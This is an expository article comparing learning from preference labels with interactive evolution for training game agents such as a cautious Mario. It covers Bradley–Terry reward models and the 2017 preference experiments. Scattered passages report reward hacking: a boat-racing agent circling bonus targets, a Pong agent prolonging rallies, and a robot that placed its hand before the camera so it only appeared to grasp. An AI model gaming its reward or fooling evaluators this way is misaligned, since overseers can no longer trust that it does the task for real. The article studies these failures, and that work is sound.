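# Preference labels and interactive selection: two ways to match an agent's behaviour to a designer's intent

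## Training an agent by choosing between behaviours

Most software agents that learn by trial and error learn from a score, using a formula that a programmer writes in advance. Sometimes the person who wants a behaviour can recognise it but cannot write it down as a formula. That person can still train an agent by choosing between examples of what it does, using either of two families of methods. In *learning from preference labels*, a person compares many pairs of short recordings, software fits a model of the person's preferences to the comparisons, and the agent trains on that model. In *interactive selection*, the person picks whole behaviours from a set, and the software uses those picks directly to determine what to keep, breed from or show next. Much of the research on both concerns video games, where how a character plays can matter as much as whether it wins.

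A game designer might want a bot that plays *Super Mario Bros.* cautiously, for example to find out how a timid player would fare on a new level. The designer can easily pick out the cautious bot from two recordings, but defining caution is harder. A cautious Mario keeps away from enemies, but not so far that he never finishes the level, and he hesitates before a jump unless hesitating is more dangerous. The *designer intent* is the behaviour the designer has in mind, including its style, whether or not the designer could have described it beforehand.

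### What the bot learns from

An *agent* is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. The Mario agent in *MarioMix* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) observes a three-by-three grid of terrain, the positions of the two nearest enemies and whether a cliff lies ahead. It has ten actions: walk, run, jump and quick jump, each to the left or the right, plus a jump on the spot and doing nothing. An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns each observation into an action, and in most current work it is a neural network. The agent's *behaviour* is what a viewer sees when the policy runs, and a *clip* is a recording of a few seconds of it.

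Policies that finish the same level can play it very differently. In a Mario game, one agent might sprint, another might collect every coin, and a third might wait for enemies to pass. Each of these recognisable ways of playing is a *playstyle*. In *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) treats playstyle as a style of decision-making that reflects beliefs and preferences as well as rational pursuit of a goal.

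In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. The *reward function* R(s, a) fixes that number for every action a in every situation s. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The target includes nothing else, so R has to convey all of the designer's wish for caution to the agent. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* that reinforcement learning is relatively straightforward to set up once there is an environment, a set of actions and a reward structure, and that games naturally provide all three. The game does provide a reward for winning, but it has no score for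 caution.

An engineer could try to write a reward function that gives Mario a point for each step to the right and subtracts w points for each moment spent close to an enemy. If w is small, Mario runs straight at the enemies. If w is large, the best-scoring policy may be to stop short of the first enemy and stay there. Some value in between may give a passable result, but testing each value requires another training run, and no value of w separates sensible hesitation from dithering. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) describe a similar difficulty with reward functions in general. A designer has to foresee the obstacles the agent could meet and settle every trade-off between goals, and so alternates between testing the function and revising it. A deficient function can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the agent earns a high score without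 doing what its designers meant. Their example is a boat-racing agent that learned to hit bonus targets along the track instead of heading for the finish.

### What people who make game agents complain of

Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020), in *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, interviewed seventeen professionals who create game agents. Seven worked at AAA (big-budget) studios, four at independent studios and six in industrial research labs. The interviewers recruited participants through a chain of personal contacts (snowball sampling). They recorded more than 21 hours of semi-structured interviews and coded the transcripts into themes.

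Seven of the seventeen practitioners stressed the importance of a designer's control over the agent. One AAA designer had to ask engineers to write blocks of behaviour logic, and could do little alone beyond changing the order of the blocks. An engineer at an independent studio found it a serious challenge to know which numbers in the code to change to improve something qualitative. The people who worked with reinforcement learning also had to deal with slow training. A lab designer described a cycle of setting a goal, training, watching the result and adjusting parameters, with each round taking days. A lab engineer recalled an early agent that gathered five samples a second but needed a couple of million to learn anything, so an experiment took a couple of weeks. The lab designer had also learned to distrust unusually high scores, since they came from reward hacking. Another lab engineer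 preferred to play against the agent and ask whether it was fun, and kept recordings of its attempts. Some practitioners were therefore already judging agents by eye, but they had no way to use those judgements in training.

The sample is small, and it supports the case against hand-written rewards less directly than later citations suggest. Most of the studio participants did not use reinforcement learning. They built agents from hand-made decision structures such as behaviour trees, and the AAA designer's complaint was about those. The evidence on rewards comes from the six lab participants, who were making prototypes, not shipped games. The interviews do show that designers wanted more expressive control before learned agents arrived, and that reinforcement learning, as the labs practised it, had not provided it.

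Two of the interviewers soon proposed a remedy. In *Acting with Style*, Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021) argued that designers must be able to specify both an agent's goal and how it reaches that goal, and that a style is much easier to recognise than to describe mathematically. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning*, an article on the same prototype, gives the examples of a stealth game, where characters should creep along the edges of buildings, and a game about cyborg warriors, where they should charge through the scene. It is unclear how to write a reward for "stealthy" or "boisterous". Also, the people who decide on style often don't write the AI code.

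Their prototype was a simple navigation task in which an agent had to reach a goal behind two walls as fast as possible. The agent learned to scrape along the walls, and a hand-written penalty for being close to them made it stay too far away when weighted too heavily. The team then kept the agent that could already do the task and used the designer's feedback only to change its style. The designer compared two clips side by side and chose left, right or even. These choices trained a network to predict how well a situation matched the desired style, and the agent trained further on that prediction plus its original task reward. Fifty comparisons were enough to produce the more central path the team wanted.

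The task and style rewards still had to be balanced. In one misconfigured run, the agent went to the point farthest from the walls and ignored the goal. Aytemiz and colleagues therefore let the designer set a performance floor in concrete terms, such as reaching the goal within 15 seconds. A scheduler raises the weight on style while the agent performs above the floor and shrinks it towards zero as performance falls to the floor. When the floor was set at the agent's starting performance, its path hardly changed, but with lower floors it stayed farther from the walls. The team also used potential-based reward shaping, which subtracts the previous step's style reward from the current total so that the agent cannot accumulate reward by repeatedly entering and leaving a favoured spot. In theory this leaves the best policy for the original task unchanged, so the style reward can affect the agent's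 final behaviour only if training stops short of that policy or several policies are equally good.

The evidence from the prototype is thin. The researchers played the part of the designer themselves and had not yet run a user study. They measured success by the average distance to the nearest wall, so the experiment shows that fifty choices can recover a style that someone could have approximated in code. It did not test whether the method works for a style that nobody can write down, and the researchers expected more complex styles and environments to need more comparisons. They also acknowledged that a preference carries only one bit of information, and asked whether rankings or demonstrations might carry more.

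### Whether the need is still there

In *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) also describe translating qualitative design goals into reward functions as difficult and unintuitive. They trained agents for *EA SPORTS FC 25* and *Battlefield 6* at Electronic Arts, and they know of no work that gives designers an authoring tool for shaping such qualities in production. They consider it an unexplored question whether designers should give feedback as demonstrations, preference comparisons or finer-grained rewards. *UBCL* (2025) likewise finds that reinforcement learning approaches often lack explicit ways to steer an agent towards a particular human-like persona.

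Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, give the example of winning races while maintaining good sportsmanship, a goal that most people would recognise but few could quantify. They also observe that a user's first description is often imperfect, and that users refine their idea of the best agent by watching agents. If so, designers form their intent partly by watching, and a method that shows them behaviour early helps them work out what they want as well as express it.

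Tuning reward weights by hand also remains brittle. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite and colleagues, 2025), a human expert adjusted a handful of reward weights for a racing task over several rounds. The agent reached a 93.6% success rate, then fell to 26% after the expert changed the weights once more. The expert worked from summary statistics and never saw the car drive, so the drop may be due as much to this limited information as to hand-tuning itself.

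However, hand-written rewards did produce the intended style in two cases. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) designed a reward for a football goalkeeper with help from a professional goalkeeper. It rewarded saves, encouraged play near the middle line and penalised noisy movement, because a human keeper has to conserve energy and the agent never tires. Against an experienced human player, the new keeper saved 54% of shots, compared with 48% for the hand-coded keeper. The player found its movement much more realistic, and the next release of the game used the method. Reaching this result took extensive experimentation, and a full training run lasted 18 to 24 hours.

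In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Sony researchers Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to play *Horizon Forbidden West*, an action game in which the heroine fights animal-like machines. They used a fixed task reward plus eighteen weighted style rewards, and a user can change the weights during play. Across 57,000 test battles, the damage the agent dealt largely matched the requested style. However, most of these styles are things a program can count, such as the share of damage from a given weapon. When rewarded for removing parts from a machine, the agent learned to use explosive ammunition that often blew off several parts at once, which the researchers call a crude strategy. The win rate also fell from nearly 100% to 40% as the weight on close combat rose.

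A formula can therefore capture a style if the game already records the quantities that define it, or if a studio can afford an expert and a long search. The case for choosing between behaviours is strongest when neither condition holds, though demonstration is an alternative even then. In *Demonstration of MANA*, Tahmasbi, Singh and colleagues (2026) let a *Minecraft* developer take over a character and act out its temperament. After about two minutes of play, a language model turned the record into a persona and a set of rules, and the character continued as a cowardly farmer or an aggressive fighter. They report a few worked scenarios but no measured comparison. Demonstration also demands more of the person than choosing does, because they have to perform the behaviour rather than just recognise it.

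### Mario by labels and Mario by selection

To train a cautious Mario with preference labels, an engineer first trains a policy that can finish levels. The designer watches pairs of clips from this policy and marks the more cautious clip in each pair, and each mark is a *preference label*. Software fits a *reward model* to the labels, so that clips the designer preferred tend to score higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on that score together with the task reward, and the designer labels more clips from the new policy. The best-known form of this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

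In interactive selection, the designer looks at several Marios, called a *candidate set*, and picks the ones that look right. In *interactive evolution*, the software breeds the next set from those picks and drops the rest. The designer keeps picking until a cautious enough Mario appears. The candidates can also come from a *behaviour library* of policies that developers trained in advance. In MarioMix, for example, the designer searches such a library and assigns a playstyle to each segment of a level.

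### Three questions that separate the methods

The two methods differ in how much control the designer has over which behaviours they see. In the labelling loop, software draws pairs of clips from the current policy's behaviour, and the designer compares them. In interactive selection, the designer's last pick influences the next set. A MarioMix user can ask for more behaviours like a favourite, or play a stretch of the game and get back the closest match in the library. A designer who wants a specific behaviour, such as caution, can therefore search for it in MarioMix, but when labelling has to wait for it to appear in the clips.

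A label changes the reward model, which represents the person's taste, and affects Mario only through further training. A pick acts directly on the policy, which stays, becomes a parent or takes over part of a level. In their survey, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi similarly distinguish feedback on the reward function from feedback on the policy. They suggest that where many objectives conflict, people may find it easier to indicate whether a policy is correct than to explain the goal through rewards, but they warn that the person must then know a nearly optimal policy. That warning applies to advice on single actions. Picking whole behaviours demands less of the designer, who only has to recognise a good one, though the candidate set must contain one.

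A reward model can score Mario's behaviour on levels the designer has not looked at, as often as training requires. Its scores there can be wrong, and a policy that trains against it for long enough may exploit the errors. This is reward hacking with a learned reward instead of a written one. Selection on its own produces no reward model. The chosen Mario will still act on a new level, but a person has to watch him to find out whether he still looks cautious.

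These are differences of degree, since both methods learn from choices. MarioMix presents its candidates two at a time, much as a labelling tool does. In Ma and colleagues' system, an AI model that views video makes the comparisons, and the software uses each one twice. It first uses them to pick the best of several trained agents to build on in the next round, and later to screen out unpromising reward functions. A designer who has been labelling clips may also make a selection, by saving the policy for a version of Mario that looks exactly right and stopping there.

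## The case for preference labels

Preference labels only require a person to recognise the desired behaviour, not to demonstrate it. For example, a designer can tell a clean backflip from a botched one, but would struggle to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip by controlling each joint. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares a person in this position to a sports coach, who usually cannot match the athlete's performance but can still give useful feedback.

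Comparing clips also spares people from having to choose reward values. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes two difficulties with choosing them, besides the trade-offs and reward hacking discussed above. First, a reward function often has to guide the agent towards the goal as well as define it, and experimenters find it hard to balance the two. Second, some outcomes should never happen, such as the death of a patient in a cancer-treatment problem, but an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms, so someone has to choose an arbitrary finite penalty. Wirth and colleagues see preferences as a way to open reinforcement learning to non-experts.

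Preference labels also help when a policy needs more experience than anyone can watch, which may be hundreds or thousands of hours. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people label a small sample of clips and used a reward model to score everything else. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that training a simulated backflip took less than an hour of one person's time and about 70 hours of experience for the agent. The person compared about 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, or 45 minutes of footage, which is roughly 1% of the total. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) say that a person has to review around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour.

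### How the algorithm works

Researchers had trained agents from preferences before 2017, but on small problems. The closest predecessors worked on simulated systems with four degrees of freedom, assumed the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features, and asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and the whole runs with clips of one to two seconds. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as these predecessors, with less than ten times as much human time.

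Their software maintains two networks, a policy and a reward model r̂(o, a), which scores each action a given an observation o. Three processes carry out the labelling loop outlined earlier for Mario:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The software takes pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person, who picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
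3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

The processes are asynchronous, meaning that none of them stops to wait for the others.

The reward model keeps changing, so the policy's objective keeps changing too. Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that cope with this: advantage actor-critic for Atari games and trust region policy optimisation for simulated robots. Both are *on-policy*, meaning they learn from what the current policy has just done and then discard that data.

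The timing of the labels matters too. On the robot tasks, the person gave a quarter of the labels at the start, while the policy was still acting at random. The labelling rate then declined gradually, halving by the time the agent had experienced two million frames. The early labels give the reward model a reasonable start, and the later ones correct it as the agent reaches new situations.

#### Turning a label into a reward

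A label records only which clip is better, but the policy needs a reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues connect the two with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Let R_A be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R_B the sum over clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is then:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

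Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the probability that the labeller prefers clip A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Sums of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because only the difference counts. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings likewise gives the chance that one beats the other. The labels therefore don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so the software rescales the rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the policy trains on them.

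The *cross-entropy loss* measures how far a prediction was from the person's answer:

loss = −[μ_A ln P(A ≻ B) + μ_B ln P(B ≻ A)]

Here μ_A and μ_B record the person's answer: 1 and 0 for A, 0 and 1 for B, and ½ each for a tie. The software leaves out pairs marked "can't tell". In the example, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person picks A, −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if they pick B, and 0.81 for a tie. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss over the stored labels. A surprising answer has more effect than an expected one, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the two sums has size 0.73 if the person picks B and 0.27 if they pick A.

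A label applies to a whole clip and does not show which moment the designer based it on. In a clip that the designer marked as more cautious, Mario may have paused before a jump and also picked up a coin. The reward model can credit the pause rather than the coin only after fitting other clips in which one occurs without the other. The formula also does not depend on when in the clip something happened.

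#### Allowing for mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong key, and the basic formula assigns a large loss to some of these mistakes. If R_A exceeds R_B by 10 and the person picks B by accident, the loss is about 10, more than thirty times the loss for an expected answer in the example above. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. In the example, the 73% becomes 71%, and the loss for picking B falls from 1.31 to 1.23. With a gap of 10, the loss for picking B falls from 10 to about 3, which is now the maximum loss for any single choice.

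#### Choosing what to ask

The software trains an *ensemble* of reward models, usually three. Each one learns from its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so some labels appear several times and others not at all. The policy's reward is the average of the models' normalised outputs.

The ensemble also helps choose the queries. The software draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it will show, predicts the person's answer with each reward model, and shows the person the pairs on which the predictions differ most. If the three predictions of the chance that the person prefers A are 90%, 50% and 20%, the answer will correct at least one of the models, whereas if they are 74%, 73% and 72%, the answer will probably change little. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation to asking the most valuable question, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing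 pairs at random.

### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure the result. They also removed other clues to the goal. If an attempt ends whenever a simulated robot falls over, the agent can learn that falling is bad, so they removed such endings. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score.

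Contractors provided the labels for most of these tasks. They read a short description and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. They took 3 to 5 seconds per query on average, and each experiment required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For comparison, the team also trained some agents on labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher hidden reward, and others on the hidden reward itself.

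On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, although training was less stable. With 1,400 labels from the program, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward guided the agents better because it rewarded behaviour that usually leads to high reward. Human labels were 50% to 100% as useful as the program's, except on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot. There they did clearly better, apparently because the contractors were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

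The seven Atari games were harder. Each agent trained on 5,500 human labels, and the results varied widely between games:

- In *BeamRider* and *Pong*, 3,300 labels from the program matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning.
- In *Seaquest* and *Qbert*, the program's labels eventually brought the agent close to that level, but more slowly.
- In *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, the agent improved a good deal without ever catching up.
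- In *Enduro*, a racing game, human labels beat the reinforcement learning algorithm that used the real score. An agent exploring at random rarely manages to overtake, and the contractors gave it credit for any progress towards passing a car.

On most games, agents trained on human labels did as well as agents trained on the same number of labels from the program, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer of the program's labels. Contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other and worked at uneven speeds. With human labels, the *Qbert* agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike and colleagues list *Breakout* as a second complete failure, though the technical paper reports that the agent scored 20 there, or 50 with enough labels. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run,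 so small differences between games may be due to chance.

#### Behaviours without a reward function

The team then taught three behaviours for which the benchmarks had no reward. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned from 900 queries to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned from 800 queries to move forward on one leg. Each of these took less than an hour of labelling. In *Enduro*, the agent learned from about 1,300 queries to keep its car level with the traffic instead of overtaking it, though changes in the background disrupted this.

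For comparison, OpenAI also wrote a reward function for the backflip by hand. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends on the robot's height and a few other quantities. Writing it took two hours, roughly twice the human time needed for the labels. The robot did flip, but in OpenAI's judgement much less elegantly than the one trained on labels.

#### Who gave the labels

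Contractors labelled the Atari games and six of the eight robot tasks. One of the researchers labelled the other two, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. The researchers also provided all the labels for the backflip, the one-legged run and the level driving. Leike and colleagues' article for general readers gives the backflip as an example of what non-expert feedback can teach, but that feedback came from the people who designed the method.

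The contractors followed instructions rather than their own taste. For Hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the centre of the robot moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by height. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes, then judged clips using a list of good and bad events, such as shooting enemy ships and getting shot. Their results show that non-experts can apply a stated standard quickly and accurately enough to train an agent. The researchers' own labels show that the method can convey a goal that has no ready-made reward. No non-expert in the experiments taught a style that only that person could recognise, as a game designer who wants a cautious Mario would have to.

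#### Why comparisons, and why clips

The team also tested whether comparisons lose information that a numerical score would carry. They trained the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward, supplied by a program, instead of a preference. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where the software reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better. Human inconsistency cannot explain these results, since a program gave the scores. In practice it would be a further disadvantage of scores, because the researchers found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for the robots.

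Clips also worked far better than single frames on the robot tasks. Longer clips improved the reward model more per comparison but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, their judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The team aimed for the shortest length at which judging time became proportional.

The method depends on what the person can see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. Adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth solved that particular problem. A person also has to keep labelling as the policy changes, or the agent may exploit errors in the reward model, as a *Pong* agent did by prolonging a rally endlessly.

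### Getting more from each label

Leike and colleagues acknowledged that comparing hundreds or thousands of pairs was impractical. In an early response, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gave the agent a head start by combining labels with expert demonstrations on nine games. But this gives up part of the original argument, because someone now has to be able to play the game well.

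#### PEBBLE

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) reduced the number of labels in *PEBBLE* without using demonstrations. They saw two kinds of waste in the earlier procedure. An untrained agent moves at random, so the first clips give a person almost nothing to choose between. On-policy algorithms also use each piece of experience only once, which lengthens training and increases the burden on the person.

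PEBBLE therefore begins with a period of exploration without any labels. In each situation s, the agent receives this reward:

r = log ‖s − s_k‖

Here s_k is the k-th nearest of the situations the agent has already stored. The reward is high in situations unlike those the agent has met before, so the agent learns to move in varied ways. By the time the person starts labelling, the clips show behaviour worth comparing.

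After that, PEBBLE keeps all the agent's experience and trains on it repeatedly. This would normally be unstable, because new labels change the reward model and make the stored rewards outdated. To prevent this, PEBBLE recalculates every stored reward each time the reward model changes. On a four-legged walking task, this relabelling improved performance considerably, and the exploration period improved it further.

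Lee and colleagues ran their main comparisons with a *scripted teacher*, a program that labels clips according to a hidden reward function. On simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels performed as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. A rebuilt version of the 2017 method did not match its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with more labels. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a standard benchmark for simulated manipulation.

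The researchers then labelled one-second clips themselves, spending at most an hour on it. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 labels, compared with 900 in 2017. With 200 labels, a four-legged robot learned to wave whichever front leg the researchers chose. Walker, a two-legged robot, also learned to walk naturally on both legs from 200 labels. With the benchmark's hand-written reward, it had achieved top scores while walking on only one leg.

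The drop from 900 labels to 50 is striking, but the comparison was not controlled. The two teams used different learning algorithms, and neither measured the quality of the flips. Both teams' labellers were also team members who knew what kinds of answers would help.

#### SURF

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to get more out of labels that a person has already given. In *pseudo-labelling*, the reward model labels further pairs of clips itself when its confidence reaches a threshold of 99% or 99.9%, depending on the task. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 99% confidence requires a gap of about 4.6 between the summed rewards of the two clips, so only very uneven pairs qualify. *Temporal cropping* trims the two clips at random and keeps the original label, on the assumption that the person would still prefer the same one.

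SURF builds on PEBBLE and can use either technique alone, but combining them worked best. In a Meta-World task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 labels to match an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. In a walking task, the advantage was greatest with the fewest labels (50 or 100).

Neither technique adds information about what the person wants. Pseudo-labels make the reward model more certain of what it already predicts, which helps if the prediction is right. If the model treats slowness as caution and does so with high confidence, pseudo-labels will reinforce the error. Park and colleagues understate the human time when they say that 100 or 1,000 queries take only a few minutes. At the 3 to 5 seconds per query that the contractors needed in 2017, 1,000 queries would take 50 to 83 minutes.

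#### Later methods

Many newer methods aim to improve the questions people are asked. *SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs of clips with clearly different movements, which are easier to compare, and directs the agent's exploration towards situations that interest the person. Its tests covered six simulated and four real-world robot tasks. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) collects candidate pairs in batches, so that several people can answer at the same time, and uses the statistical theory of experimental design to pick the most informative pairs. Its mathematical guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as the work before 2017 did.

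*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a learned model of its surroundings so that it can plan ahead. While labels are still available, the agent seeks out behaviour whose predicted reward is high or about which its models are uncertain. On Meta-World, it learned most tasks from less experience than PEBBLE-style methods. *PB²* (2025) explores with a population of agents instead of one, and was tested on small navigation tasks with only 4 to 20 queries.

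Other methods need fewer labels because they give the agent more to start from. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts with a rough hand-written reward and improves it with labels. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, combine labels with demonstrations ranked by a teacher, including failed ones. They found that a mixture of feedback types often worked better than a single type. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) has the agent learn a general representation of its environment before using any labels. These methods require, respectively, a passable first reward, a few demonstrations and a stock of past experience, which a designer may not have.

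### How much of the progress rests on simulated labels

Most of the progress since 2017 comes from tests in which a program did the labelling. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate robot policies, describes a shift in this line of work from human judges to learned or simulated ones. According to *PrefCLM* (2024), most existing studies use scripted teachers. The experiments in SURF, and those by Nabail and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues, used only scripted teachers. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) generates its labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses synthetic labels for all of its main results. *SPLC* (2026), which trains robots to move through crowds, generates labels automatically even in its intended use, because people struggle to give enough accurate labels.

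Researchers have good practical reasons to label clips with a program instead of human teachers. Park and colleagues say human teachers would be ideal but would make it hard to evaluate algorithms quickly and quantitatively. With a program, researchers can label thousands of clips for every method they compare and repeat the experiment with different random seeds.

Researchers have also tried to make simulated teachers more like people. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the one in B-Pref, a benchmark from 2021. One setting controls how reliably the teacher prefers the clip with the higher reward, and another gives more weight to the end of a clip, as a short-sighted person might. It can also skip pairs in which too little happens and give wrong answers at a chosen rate. *PB²* assigns random labels when two clips have nearly equal rewards. *Deployable Human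 Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) alters 16% of the labels in one test and 28% in another.

A scripted teacher needs a reward function even when it makes errors, so the main limitation of these experiments is that they cover only goals someone has already written down. A method that needs 400 labels to recover the reward for opening a window may need many more for a style such as caution, where the important differences are subtle and the person's standard may shift during labelling.

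Simulated teachers also tend to follow the same formula that the reward model assumes, and real people may not. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers trained people to judge clips by one of two rules: the total reward collected, or the regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. Each person labelled 50 pairs, and the trained groups' labels fitted the intended rule better than those of an untrained control group. Untrained labellers therefore choose somewhat differently from the way the software assumes.

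#### Tests with people

Fewer results use human labels, but they are fairly encouraging. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares human and scripted teachers on seven sets of recorded robot behaviour. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. Most scores changed little, but the score on one walking task fell from 108.1 to 90.8. The human labels for the robot-arm tasks came from four people with no background in robotics. These tasks still had known goals, so the comparison measures the effect of human error, not whether labels can convey a private taste.

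*Residual Reward Models* tested its method with five volunteers, who answered 400 queries in total on the window-opening task. The resulting agent learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. But the labelling screen showed each clip's total reward above the animation as a "soft reference". The volunteers could therefore see roughly what a scripted teacher would have answered, so the test is weaker evidence about unaided human judgement.

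*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* includes a test on crowd-sourced labels and suggests that they may mix several distinct preferences that are hard for the algorithms to capture. Using one designer's labels avoids this problem, but that designer then has to do all the labelling.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) tested its method with real users on a car-racing game. The software first learns a simulation of the game from old recordings. A user drives in this simulation for a few minutes, making mistakes deliberately or by accident, and then compares pairs of clips from the drive. The user's driving provides varied examples from the start, so nobody has to wait for the agent to improve between rounds of labelling. Preferences led to substantially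 better driving than the other kinds of feedback in the study.

Users could also give a reason for a choice, such as that one car had driven onto the grass. The reason changes the target in the cross-entropy loss. An ordinary preference might have a target of 0.75, which the reward model matches exactly when the two sums differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. A preference for safety can have a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the sums further apart. The label then encodes how much the choice matters as well as which option the user preferred. In the experiments, this made the agent safer in the respects that users had named, sometimes at the expense of performance or of other aspects of safety. The method is more demanding for users than choosing between clips, because they must be able to drive the simulated car well enough to produce useful examples.

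## The case for breeding behaviours by hand

Preference labels replace a hand-written reward with a learned one. Interactive evolution needs neither reward, because the person alone chooses which behaviours the software breeds from.

Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers on the method and contrasted two ways of using human taste. The *analytical* approach models how a person judges and builds that model into the software. Interactive evolution takes a *synthetic* approach, in which a person judges the results as the software runs, and the software uses those judgements without modelling how the person reached them. Takagi preferred this because a perfect model of someone's preferences is difficult to build. The research grew out of work by the biologist Richard Dawkins, who bred insect-like drawings on a computer in 1986, and much of it still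 concerned pictures in 2001. Takagi counted 42 papers on graphic art and animation but only 14 on control and robotics.

The designer can also change their mind in any round. If they start to want a bolder Mario, they can pick one, whereas with preference labels they would have to discard their earlier answers or outweigh them with new ones. Woolley and Stanley (2012), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, expect people's criteria to shift during a run, and they involve a person mainly because people can notice and pursue unexpected finds. But earlier picks still have some influence, because they have narrowed the population. If every surviving Mario is timid, the designer has to wait for a mutation to produce a bold one.

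### One round of breeding

In 2016, Sørensen, Olsen and Risi presented a system for breeding controllers for *Super Mario Bros.* Mautschke (2019), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Controllers in Games*, a student review, describes how it works. One round goes as follows:

1. The software starts with a population of small neural networks, each of which is a policy for Mario. A network receives much the same information as the MarioMix agent, with nine inputs for the grid around Mario, four for the two nearest enemies, and two for whether Mario is on the ground and able to jump. It has one output for each of six buttons and presses a button when that output passes 0.5. If left and right both pass, the stronger one wins.
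2. Each network plays the game while the software records it.
3. The user watches nine short animated clips and picks a favourite.
4. The software copies the chosen network with small random changes, called *mutations*. Systems that allow several picks can also combine two parents, which is called *crossover*.
5. The offspring become the next population, and the round starts again.

Mutation is random, so the person's picks give the search its direction. Many evolutionary systems also carry the best individual over unchanged, which is called *elitism*, so that a lucky find isn't lost in the next round.

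### How NEAT changes a network

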